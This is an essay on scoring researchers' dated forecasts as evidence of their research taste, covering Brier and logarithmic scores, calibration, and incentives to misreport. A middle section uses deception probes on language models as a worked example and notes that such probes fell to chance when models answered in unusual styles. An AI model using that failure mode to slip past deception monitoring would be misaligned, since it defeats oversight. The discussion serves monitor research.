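# Scoring researchers' advance predictions as a check on their unexplained research judgment

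## The proposal to score research judgment instead of asking for reasons

Research taste is a researcher's judgment about which problems, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing. Experienced researchers rely on it constantly but often cannot give reasons for it, which makes it hard for others to check. Some people have proposed checking it without asking for reasons, by having researchers write down forecasts of how research will turn out and scoring those forecasts once the outcomes are known. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when the economist Robin Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific questions.

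Suppose a senior researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control, asks a funder for two years of salary to work on a direction that almost nobody else is pursuing. When the funder asks why, she says it feels promising. She can list a few hints if he insists, but none would persuade a sceptic, and she admits they are not really why she believes it. Funding her would mean relying on a feeling, but the funder knows less about the subject than she does, and by turning her down he may be ignoring the best information he has.

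People do give money based on such feelings. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who posts as ricraz, counted about $460,000 in grants, $360,000 of it his own money, and said he now wanted to donate in a way that "bets on" his research taste. The funder in the example, unlike Ngo, has to rely on someone else's taste.

### Intuition with slow feedback

The observation that good scientists choose their work by feel is old. Brain Pickings' *On Scientific Taste* (2012) quotes the scientist W. I. B. Beveridge, who compared taste in research to the way a practised writer chooses words. The writer feels that a sentence is right and only occasionally stops to check the grammar. A scientist with taste may likewise be unable to state his reasons, because he sees only a vague hint that a line of work leads towards some crucial question.

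In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher writing as colah (2021), used "research taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also includes choosing what to read and which methods to try. The broader definition fits practice better because a project involves many small choices of the same kind, such as which odd result to chase, when to give up on an approach, and which experiment will give a clear answer.

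Much of this feeling comes from practice. A researcher's intuition starts out poor and improves as she sees how ideas turn out, much as a neural network improves with training data. An experiment may produce a result in hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether a problem was a good choice, and Olah estimated that a researcher gets only a few pieces of such feedback a year. At three a year, someone with a decade of experience has had about thirty cases from which to learn how to choose problems.

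Researchers also tend to become confident in their judgment before it is accurate. The machine-learning researcher who writes as agarriga, in *Two rules for good research taste*, describes taste as a reflex of excitement or doubt, in extreme cases with a racing heart or a clenched throat. Early on, the writer felt strongly drawn to Bayesian machine learning, a mathematically demanding way of building uncertainty into models, and spent years mastering it before concluding that it would never work. A mistaken attraction can be as strong as a sound one, so a funder has good reason to want evidence besides the feeling.

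### Why funders ask for reasons

Funders usually know less about the work than the applicant does, so they ask for a written explanation of why the problem matters and how solving it would help. They can check this explanation and compare it with other applications. It also offers some protection against grants based on friendship or reputation.

Funders can ask for reasons in considerable detail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, and its *How to apply* asked for a well-defined problem statement, a plan with expected outcomes, and "pathways for impact". According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and had those applicants sharpen their theory of change, or account of how the work would lead to the result they wanted, before it funded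 60. An applicant who wrote only that her direction felt promising would presumably have been rejected at the first screening, however good her research judgment.

Asking for reasons can also distort grantmakers' choices. Drawing on his experience as a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2017) observed in *Projects, People and Processes* that staff who must persuade a decision-maker often recommend the grants they can easily justify over the ones they think best. The opposite complaint is that reasons are too easy to produce. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, argues that the future could unfold in so many ways that almost anyone can find a scenario in which their work helps. If both complaints are right, requiring written justification excludes some good judgment because nobody can explain it, while still letting through some bad judgment backed by plausible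 reasons.

### How a scored record would work

Under the proposal, a researcher records a dated forecast before an experiment runs, assigning a probability or number to a stated outcome. She might, for instance, give a 70% chance that a new method will beat the standard one on a given test by 1 March. In March someone checks the result, and a scoring rule measures how far the forecast was from it. Over the years, the scores form a track record, which must include all her scored forecasts, even the bad ones. When she next reports that a direction feels promising, the funder weighs that feeling by her record.

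Researchers have to make their forecasts before seeing the results, because people easily find any result obvious once they know it. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld demonstrated this in a 1949 review of a huge study of American soldiers. He listed several supposed findings with obvious explanations, such as that men from the countryside were in better spirits in the army than city men because they were more used to hardship. He then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite in every case, and added that readers would also have called the true findings obvious if he had given those first.

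The economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) developed the proposal most fully in *Predict science to improve science*, a short article in *Science* that called for the systematic collection of forecasts of research results. They wanted the forecasts to show how surprising a result is and to make null results easier to publish, since finding no effect is interesting if experts expected one. They also wanted to use the forecasts to improve predictions and experimental design, and the idea of weighting people by their record is part of this third use.

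They imagine a team of behavioural researchers who are helping a city attract a wider mix of people to its police force. The researchers have thought of twelve ways to appeal to minority applicants, but their sample is large enough to test only three. The team has logged its members' forecasts for several years and knows who has been accurate. So it asks for forecasts on each idea, combines them, giving more weight to the accurate members, and drops the ideas that look unlikely to succeed. Alternatively, it can favour the ideas it would learn most from testing.

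DellaVigna and colleagues call the accurate members "superforecasters", a term from geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes the winning strategy in those tournaments, which was to pick the top performers each year and put them together in elite teams. Their accuracy stayed high two years in a row, although people picked for an exceptional year would normally slip back towards the average.

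In the police example, the team already has its dozen ideas, and each forecast concerns the result of one trial. The alignment funder wants to know whether a whole direction deserves two years of somebody's life, which is a broader question. No single trial can settle it, and a forecast that "this will turn out to have been worth doing" is much harder to check. The three economists also built the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect narrower forecasts like the police team's, and its results bear on how much skill to expect from researchers.

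### What a record is supposed to do

People who argue about scored records often confuse three claims: that a record can replace written reasons, that it can supplement them, and that it measures something else.

The first version of the proposal replaces written justifications with scored forecasts. A funder reads a justification to judge whether the applicant's judgment is sound. If years of scored forecasts already show this, the essay is unnecessary, and it favours people who write well. We trust an experienced mechanic who can hear that an engine is failing before he can name the fault, because he has been right before. Karnofsky went some way towards this position. He was willing to defer entirely to a programme officer, the member of staff who recommends grants, on about 10% of that officer's portfolio, even where he could see no case for the grants, as long as the possible harm was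 manageable. But he wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of the portfolio, and to see how another 40% might look exciting with more context. His trust came from discussing those grants, whereas a defender of replacement would base that trust on the scored record.

Those who see the record as a supplement ask less of it. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk about the platform, Vivalt argued that forecasts are worth gathering if they are at least somewhat informative, because they add to a decision-maker's other evidence. Her reason is close to the usual case for taste. People absorb a great deal about how programmes work in different places, and formal studies cover too little of it. A researcher is lucky to have five studies of one intervention, while hundreds of factors might explain why it worked in one town and failed in another. Forecasts capture some of what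 people have absorbed. On this view, the alignment funder reads the researcher's page of reasons and looks at her record, using each to correct the other. Some funders already do something similar with ordinary evidence of past work. ARM Fund, which supports work on AI risk, treats an applicant's theory of change and her earlier successes as separate factors in *Our grantmaking process*, and will sometimes back a project whose case for impact is vague.

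A critic can accept that the scores are honest and the skill is real, but still object that the record measures something else, because predicting how an experiment will come out is a different ability from knowing which experiment to run. A researcher might correctly forecast a hundred results that nobody needed, or pick the problem that opens up a field without any idea of what she will find. Recent attempts to measure the taste of AI systems also separate the two abilities. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, calls the prediction of results "an instrumental capability for experimental taste", meaning a skill that helps with taste, and tests it separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores a model by how often it agrees with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better, and does not score outcomes.

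Someone who holds this last view can still want forecasts as a supplement, since a skill that helps with taste should carry some information about it. The view is much harder to reconcile with using forecasts as a replacement.

### Reading a small record

Whichever claim one holds, the scores have to be interpretable. Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, raised this worry with Behavioral Scientist, asking what a scientist should make of the difference if one prediction gets a 92 and others an 85 or a 74. In an invented example, the alignment researcher plans four experiments, each comparing a new method of hers with the standard one, and forecasts the chance that hers will perform better.

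| Experiment | Her forecast | Did her method win? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes (1) | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| B | 70% | No (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| C | 20% | No (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| D | 10% | No (0) | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, here 0.70 divided by 4, or 0.175. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Her score is better than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time, whatever the outcomes.

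But 50% is a weak benchmark. The simplest forecast a sensible outsider could make is the base rate, which is how often outcomes of this kind occur. If new methods have won about one in four such comparisons in the past, the outsider forecasts 25% each time and scores 0.1875 on these experiments. The researcher's inside knowledge has improved on that score by only 0.0125.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the things she puts at 70% should happen. Her four forecasts average 40% and her method won 25% of the time, so she looks too hopeful, though four cases are too few to conclude much. Discrimination is how well her forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure.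 Her one success, at 60%, ranks above two of the three failures, so her AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. The outsider also gets 0.5 because he gave every experiment the same forecast, even though his calibration on these four happens to be perfect.

One of these qualities can change without the other. If she had halved all her forecasts, her Brier score would have improved to about 0.156, but her AUC would have stayed at exactly 0.67 because the order of her forecasts would not have changed. The order is mainly what matters to a funder who only wants to know which of her ideas to back first, but calibration also matters if the funder needs to know how many of them will work.

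Building a record requires deciding what researchers should predict, how to score their forecasts, and how many forecasts are needed. The design also has to address the ways people can inflate a record, especially by picking convenient questions, and the problem of settling questions about research value when the answer comes late or never. Evidence on how much skill to expect comes from researchers forecasting their own projects, the replication of published findings, new social science experiments, and AI experiments and alignment proposals. Venture capital and fund management provide a comparison for whether past success lasts. The remaining questions are how a funder could use forecasts or markets to choose research, and whether the alignment researcher's record could ever replace the written case she cannot give.

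## Choosing what researchers should predict

All four forecasts in the invented record are about experiments. The alignment researcher could also have forecast whether her project would produce a working method, whether anyone else would use it, and whether it would make AI less dangerous. Her funder cares most about the last of these, which is also the hardest to check.

Researchers can predict outcomes at four levels. The experiment level is the result of a particular test. The output level is what the project produces, such as a tool, a proof or a paper. The use level is whether people outside the team adopt it, and the risk level is whether that adoption reduces the danger from AI. Another field would replace the risk level with its own goal, such as fewer deaths from a disease.

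Forecasts about experiments can be checked quickly, and a busy researcher can make dozens a year, but she makes them after she has chosen her problem. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which means choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which means working out how to solve it. Experiment forecasts mostly test tactical taste. Forecasts about risk test the reasons for choosing a problem, but it may be years before anyone can check them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty with forecasting tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

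Skill at the quick questions may not carry over to the slow ones. *Optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope* describes how its writer got good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found that the skill did not transfer well to questions about topics the writer cared about. Although this is one person's experience, it is a reason to collect forecasts at more than one level.

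### One project, eight questions

Suppose the researcher plans to train a deception probe on one language model and see whether it works on a larger one. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, and scores how likely the answer is to be deceptive. Her first draft of a forecast question is "Will the probe work on a larger model?"

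Two honest people could answer this question differently from the same results, partly because "the probe" might mean the original probe or a new one trained the same way. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on each of four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and every one had an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean test data. If a retrained probe counts, the answer is almost certainly yes, so the forecast gives her little chance to show skill.

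Using the original probe is harder. At each layer the 4-billion-parameter Gemma has 2,560 activations and the 27-billion-parameter one has 5,376, so a probe built for the small model does not fit the large one. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) handled this mismatch by learning a linear map between the activations of two models. On eight classification tasks, a probe transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model did about as well as one trained on the larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards and the tasks did not concern deception, so her question remains open.

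The word "work" is just as vague. When Kumar had the models answer in odd styles, such as pirate talk or Shakespearean English, the ordinary probes on the largest model fell to chance. A forecast that the probe would work could therefore be judged right on the clean test or wrong on the odd styles. The choice of measure matters too. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

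Even the word "deception" needs a definition. In one of Kumar's datasets, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct because the model had failed to lie when told to.

A repaired question might read: "By 31 January 2027, will a probe trained on Gemma 3 4B, transferred to Gemma 3 27B by a linear map without retraining, catch at least 50% of false answers in the attached test set while flagging at most 1% of honest ones? A false answer counts only if the model answers the same question correctly when not told to lie. If the team has not run the test by that date, the answer is no." The last sentence is there so that she cannot avoid being scored on a bad forecast by dropping the experiment.

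This becomes question 2 in the set below. The thresholds and dates are invented, but each row contains what a stranger would need to settle the question.

| Level | Question | Counts as yes if | Date | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 1. Will the carried-over probe separate false answers from honest ones on the 27B model? | AUC of at least 0.90 on the attached test set | 31 January 2027 | A named engineer outside the team, who reruns the code |
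| Experiment | 2. Will it catch false answers with few false alarms? | It catches at least 50% while flagging at most 1% of honest answers | 31 January 2027 | The same engineer |
| Output | 3. Will the team release a probe that copes with new writing styles? | Public code, and an AUC of at least 0.90 on each of four styles absent from training | 30 June 2027 | The funder's technical adviser |
| Output | 4. Will a leading conference accept the paper? | NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR lists it in the main programme | 31 December 2027 | The grant officer, from the published lists |
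| Use | 5. Will other researchers apply the method? | At least two papers with no author from the team report results with it on new models | 31 December 2028 | A research assistant who follows a written search procedure |
| Use | 6. Will an AI developer use it before releasing a model? | A safety report from one of five named developers describes using it and cites the team | 31 December 2028 | Two outside readers, with a third to break ties |
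| Risk | 7. Will it expose deception that nobody asked for? | A developer or government institute credits it with finding a case that its other checks had missed | 31 December 2030 | Three safety researchers named at the start |
| Risk | 8. Will it have reduced risk more than similar projects? | A panel ranks it in the top three of ten projects that the funder backed in the same year | 31 December 2031 | Five outside alignment researchers |

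The funder gets two scores within four months and waits five years for the last. Higher-level questions also take more judgment to settle. An engineer can rerun a test, but the panel in question 8 has to judge what would have happened without the project. It is unclear how far such a panel can be trusted, which is a problem for settling the higher-level questions.

It helps to ask how much an answer at one level should change a forecast at another. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts build networks of linked questions about AI risk, looking for questions whose answers would be informative about the larger issue. The researcher could forecast question 6 twice, first assuming the answer to question 2 is yes and then assuming it is no. If she gives 30% and 2%, the experiment matters a great deal to the project's prospects. If she gives 12% and 10%, the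 funder would learn almost nothing about whether the project will be used, even if she were superb at predicting the experiment.

Questions 1 and 7 may be even less closely related than they look. Kumar notes that in all existing benchmarks for deception probes, the model is instructed to deceive. It is still unknown whether a probe that succeeds on these benchmarks would catch a model that deceives without being told to. She could predict every experiment's result correctly and still have picked a method that fails in the cases that worry her funder.

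### Why an accurate forecaster can choose bad projects

Even with better questions about a project, a more basic problem remains: the chance of success and the value of success are separate quantities. Suppose three projects cost the same and produce nothing if they fail, and the value of success is measured in arbitrary units.

| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Expected Brier score |
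|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.25 |

The expected value is the chance multiplied by the value, so C is the best choice. The last column assumes a perfectly calibrated researcher who forecasts the true chance, *p*. With probability *p* the project succeeds and her squared error is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *p* it fails and her squared error is *p*². Her expected score is therefore

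*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both A and B, although A is worth more than twice as much as B. For C it is 0.25, the worst expected score that a perfectly calibrated forecast can have. A researcher who always found projects like C would be an excellent person to fund, but on Brier score alone she would look no better than someone who says 50% to everything.

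Having everyone forecast the same projects makes the comparison of forecasters fair, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. But the scores are still calculated without the value column, so two researchers who forecast A, B and C perfectly would receive identical scores even if one spends her career on B and the other on C.

The researcher also has a reason to prefer B to C if her funding depends on the score. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show how badly this can distort advice when an expert both recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a poor action leads to one bad outcome for certain. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest expert expects to score 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the poor one. They prove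 that no scoring rule can strictly reward honest forecasts of the detailed outcome without damaging the recommendation. A rule can safely reward an honest report of expected value.

Their solution amounts to giving the expert shares in the project. If our researcher received 1% of the value she produced, she would expect 0.10 from A, 0.045 from B and 0.15 from C, so she would choose C. This is practical for a company with a share price. An alignment funder would first have to measure the value of the research, so the scheme would operate at the risk level, where answers take longest to arrive.

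Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, makes the same objection using an example from finance. A trader thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall would be very large. Both the forecast and the bet are reasonable. Taleb adds that where a few outcomes are far larger than the rest, as with sales of new products, going ahead can be justified even when the chance of success is very low.

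Taleb also shows how much information is lost with a yes-or-no threshold. In the heavy-tailed distributions he considers, the average size of the outcomes beyond a high threshold is a fixed multiple of the threshold, α/(α − 1), where a smaller α means that extreme outcomes are more common. The multiple is 1.5 at α = 3 and about 7.7 at α = 1.15, a value he uses in an illustration. So two lines of research might have the same chance of passing some bar for success while one is worth about five times as much as the other. Taleb even says that a good yes-or-no record can be a reverse indicator of performance under some distributions. Nobody has shown that research is like that, but the arithmetic of A, B and C shows that the record can be uninformative.

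### Questions that come closer to problem choice

A funder could ask which of two projects will do better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) settled such comparisons for AI methods in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They paired ideas from the same paper that had the same goal and had gone through the same tests, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of the tests. They excluded ties and pairs with fewer than three tests. Even so, human checkers had to correct many of the labels recording which idea won, most often because software had misread whether a high number was good or bad. A high rate of successful attacks, for instance, is good in a paper about attacking models but bad in one about defending them.

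Comparing ideas is closer to a real decision than forecasting the result of one, because choosing a project means passing over others. Wen and colleagues could settle their comparisons because both ideas served the same goal, but such comparisons test only the choice of method for a given problem. Baig and colleagues compared safety proposals that could have quite different goals. They had no shared test for these, so they relied on researchers' preferences, which at first agreed only 53% of the time.

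Comparing projects can also produce the wrong ranking even when the outcomes are perfectly measurable. Suppose A and B run independently, and researchers predict which will produce more value. B wins whenever it succeeds and A fails, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The accurate forecast is that B will probably win, although A has more than twice the expected value. To rank them correctly, the funder would have to ask how much more value one project will produce than the other.

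A funder could also collect forecasts about projects the researcher did not choose. If she forecasts twenty projects that other teams have announced, she cannot improve her score by working on something predictable, and the funder sees how she judges directions she thinks are mistaken. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a related score for recommendations, which uses an independently observed outcome to value the recommended action, whether or not anyone takes the advice. This score works only when the quality of the advice can be determined from what happens.

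When forecasts determine which projects run, a forecaster can sometimes get a better score by lying. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two options an expert rates more likely to succeed. One option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the better option, and the expert's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the expert claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. (Hudson's own figures use a logarithmic score, with the same effect.) The false forecast is never scored, because the better option is never tried.

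*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that strictly rewarding honesty about every option requires the decision-maker to choose at random, giving each option some chance. A funder could do this by setting aside a little money for a lottery among all the proposals. But Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a bad enough option because it was drawn at random. Hudson instead proposes giving each of two forecasters their own score minus the other's. Steering the decision towards an easy project then raises both scores, so neither forecaster benefits. The basic version rewards honesty about the chosen project, but for rejected projects it mostly just removes the reason to lie.

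A forecaster who is competing for a grant has an incentive to understate her rivals' chances of success. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules to offset such incentives, but for a track record it's simpler to use projects that are already funded and don't compete with hers.

Forecasts about surprise test whether a researcher knows things that her field does not. Before an experiment, the funder collects sealed forecasts from her peers and compares their typical forecast, *q*, with hers, *p*. If hers is correct, her expected Brier score is better than theirs by (*p* − *q*)². Suppose she gives projects A, B and C 10%, 90% and 50%, while her peers give them 2%, 90% and 20%. Her expected advantage is then 0.0064 on A, nothing on B and 0.09 on C, so C now ranks first. She can also forecast the surprise directly, by predicting how far her peers' forecast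 will be from the result.

This changes what kind of project looks attractive. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) use ideas from forecast assessment to compare review of proposals with review of finished work. They find that judging proposals discourages risky research, while judging finished work encourages it. A researcher who disagrees with her field has little chance of persuading a panel in advance, but she may surprise it afterwards. Still, C scored highest here only because the peers were wrong about it. A surprising result can be useless, and a project can be valuable even if everyone correctly predicts how it will go. The long shot, A, also scores almost nothing on this measure, because the squared difference between 2% and 10% is small however much is at stake.

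The most direct fix is to ask for the missing column. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposed that grant reviewers forecast the probability and the value of an outcome separately. *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) reports the Federation's pilot of this idea with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Twenty experts each reviewed one of five life-science proposals, with two milestones per proposal. For each milestone, they forecast the chance of success, then the scientific and social impact if it succeeded. Ranking by expected value, which is chance multiplied by impact, would put C first.

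Reviewers liked answering "can it occur?" separately from "will it matter?", because doubts about feasibility tend to lower opinions of a project's importance. They found social impact harder to interpret, and some felt they were guessing when proposals gave too little detail about methods. Wu's team used an exponential scale for impact and told reviewers how other life scientists had scored an average grant from the US National Institutes of Health, so that the numbers would have a shared meaning. Reviewers forecast the scores that a comparable, independent panel would give some years after the project had succeeded. The federation had no grants to give, so the pilot showed that reviewers could use the method, but not that their forecasts were accurate.

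Forecasts of a project's value if it succeeds would be a large improvement on a record of probabilities alone, but they can be checked only when the project succeeds. The claim that A would be worth 100, for example, can't be checked if A fails. After ten independent projects like A, there is still about a 35% chance that none has succeeded, and a researcher who had claimed 1,000 for each would then have the same clean record as one who had claimed 100. The boldest claims about importance, when attached to the least likely successes, will therefore take the longest to check.

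None of these questions can be settled for a project that nobody runs. If the funder turns down the alignment researcher, her forecasts about her neglected direction can't be scored, and if he turns down a dozen people like her, he will never learn which of them were right. Funding a few rejected projects by lottery would settle some of these cases. It would not help with directions that nobody has proposed, since nobody can make forecasts about a project before someone thinks of it. *TastyBench* counts noticing that an anomaly deserves investigation as part of strategic taste, and a researcher may do her best work at that stage, before there is a question to forecast.

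## Scoring the forecasts, and how many are needed

To score the forecasts that do exist, the funder needs a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which the researcher cannot improve her score by misreporting her beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. The Brier score meets this standard, as a line of algebra shows.

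### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

If the researcher believes an experiment will succeed with probability *p* and reports *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Her report does not affect the first term, *p*(1 − *p*). The second term penalizes the distance between her report and her belief, and is zero only when she reports *p*. If she believes 70% but reports 90%, her expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, so exaggerating eliminates her entire expected advantage over someone who says 50% to everything.

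Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, gives the example of the plain distance between forecast and outcome. A researcher who believes an outcome is 70% likely has an expected distance of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Under that score, a researcher would score best by reporting 100% for every outcome they believe is more than 50% likely.

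The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed here so that lower is better. The two scores differ most when the forecaster is confident and wrong.

| Forecast for an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
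| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

With the logarithmic score, a forecaster who is certain and wrong even once gets a total of minus infinity, which later forecasts can't raise. The mathematics department at York switched from Brier to logarithmic scores for its football prediction tournaments after 2014. According to MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, some players then made forecasts with complete certainty towards the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

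The logarithmic score's harshness is useful for long shots. Suppose an ambitious project has a 1% chance of success and the researcher says 0.1%. Her error makes the project look a tenth as valuable as it is, but adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier score, the same as an error of 0.9 percentage points would add at 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the error at 1% is about 87 times the penalty for the one at 50%. A funder who mostly backs long shots should therefore calculate both scores and refuse forecasts of 0% and 100%. For ordinary experiments the Brier score is the better choice, because a single bad forecast has a limited effect on it.

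Neither score stays proper if the funder awards a prize for passing a threshold. If the funder renews every grant whose holder scores below 0.20, a researcher on 0.21 with three questions left has a reason to give more extreme probabilities than he believes, since a lucky result could bring him under the threshold. When MacKay was leading a York tournament, he did the reverse and submitted more cautious probabilities than he believed, to protect his lead. He concludes that a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score. A grant is usually all or nothing, so the funder can only reduce this problem, by making the forecasting record one consideration among several.

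### What a Brier score is made of

The average Brier score can be split into three parts: the difficulty of the questions, the forecaster's calibration error and her discrimination. Statisticians usually call the last two "reliability" and "resolution". *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the split to Murphy, who published it in 1973. In this invented record, the researcher made 40 forecasts using only three probabilities, and 16 of the 40 experiments succeeded.

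| Her forecast | Experiments | Successes | Success rate | (Forecast − rate)² | (Rate − 40%)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 80% | 15 | 9 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All forty | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.0175 (average) | 0.03 (average) |

Difficulty depends only on the overall success rate, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is also the score of someone who says 40% every time. The calibration error is the average of the fifth column, weighted by the number of experiments, and discrimination is the same average of the last column. Her Brier score is

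0.24 + 0.0175 − 0.03 = 0.2275.

The funder can correct a calibration error himself. If he learns that her 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time and her 50% forecasts 40% of the time, he can replace her numbers with those rates, which lowers the score to 0.21. But he can't correct poor discrimination, because if her successes and failures had received the same forecasts, he couldn't use them to choose which experiment to back, however he adjusted them.

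The table makes her look overconfident, but forty forecasts are only weak evidence that she is. Even if she had assigned them at random, the discrimination term would have averaged about 0.012, because small groups differ by chance. A perfectly calibrated researcher making the same forecasts would have an average calibration error of about 0.014, close to her 0.0175.

The Center for Open Science (COS) applied this split to a competition between automated systems that predict whether published findings will replicate. All 15 teams beat a score of 0.25 in the second round, but only 8 of 15 did in the third. The difficulty term was nearly the same in both rounds (0.247 and 0.249), so harder questions can't explain the decline. COS suspects that calibration was the problem. The teams had the results of earlier rounds, in which 52% and 55% of the findings replicated, but only 46% did in the third.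 That round had only 41 findings, and COS warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few.

### Choosing a rival forecast

Because difficulty is part of the score, a Brier score of 0.2275 means little until the funder compares it with a rival's score on the same questions. The usual comparison is the skill score:

skill score = 1 − (own Brier score ÷ rival's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the rival gets 0, and one who does worse than the rival gets a negative score. Our researcher scores 0.09 against a rival who always forecasts 50%, and 0.05 against one who always forecasts 40%.

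Comparing a researcher with someone who always says 50% requires no data. COS uses this comparison, and describes a skill score of 0.20 as a 20% improvement in skill. But always saying 50% is especially easy to beat when the outcomes are lopsided. If one experiment in ten succeeds, a person who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill score of 0.64 while knowing nothing about any particular experiment. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger calculate in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters achieve 68% of the possible improvement over always saying 50% on their test. A funder can't judge how impressive that is without knowing what score the base rates would have earned.

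The base rate is a fairer benchmark, provided that the funder decides which past cases count and fixes the rate before the results come in. New methods probably win most published comparisons, since researchers seldom publish the ones that lose, but they may win only one time in four in the team's own notebooks. A researcher who beats the base rate from published comparisons may only have noticed that journals are selective.

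Dividing by the rival's score also causes a technical problem. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. In the extreme case of a single question on which the rival says 25%, the rival scores 0.5625 after a success and 0.0625 after a failure, so dividing makes the researcher's own error count nine times as much after a failure. If she believes the chance of success is 50%, she gets the best expected skill score by reporting 10%. The incentive to misreport fades as independent forecasts accumulate, but the funder can avoid it by subtracting instead. The rival's Brier score minus hers, which can be called her lead, is proper because she has no influence over the rival's score. The skill score is still useful for presenting the result.

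The average forecast of a researcher's peers on the same questions is a demanding benchmark for her own forecasts. Using the same questions matters a great deal. In an analysis of forecasts by language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to which question a model was answering and only 0.5% to which model answered it. Human researchers may differ more than those models did, but their raw scores will still depend heavily on the questions, so people can improve their scores by choosing easy ones. Bastani and colleagues adjust for difficulty when forecasters answer different sets of questions, but the adjustment is less reliable when the sets overlap less.

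The funder should compare a researcher's score with the score of the peers' average forecast, not with the average of their individual scores. Suppose one peer says 20% and another says 60%. If the experiment succeeds, their scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, but someone who copies their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it fails, the peers' scores average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. Either way, the copier gets a better (lower) score than the peers' average without knowing anything about the experiment. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this always happens unless the peers all agree. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each person's forecast with the crowd's median at the time she made it, which also stops latecomers from gaining by having seen more news.

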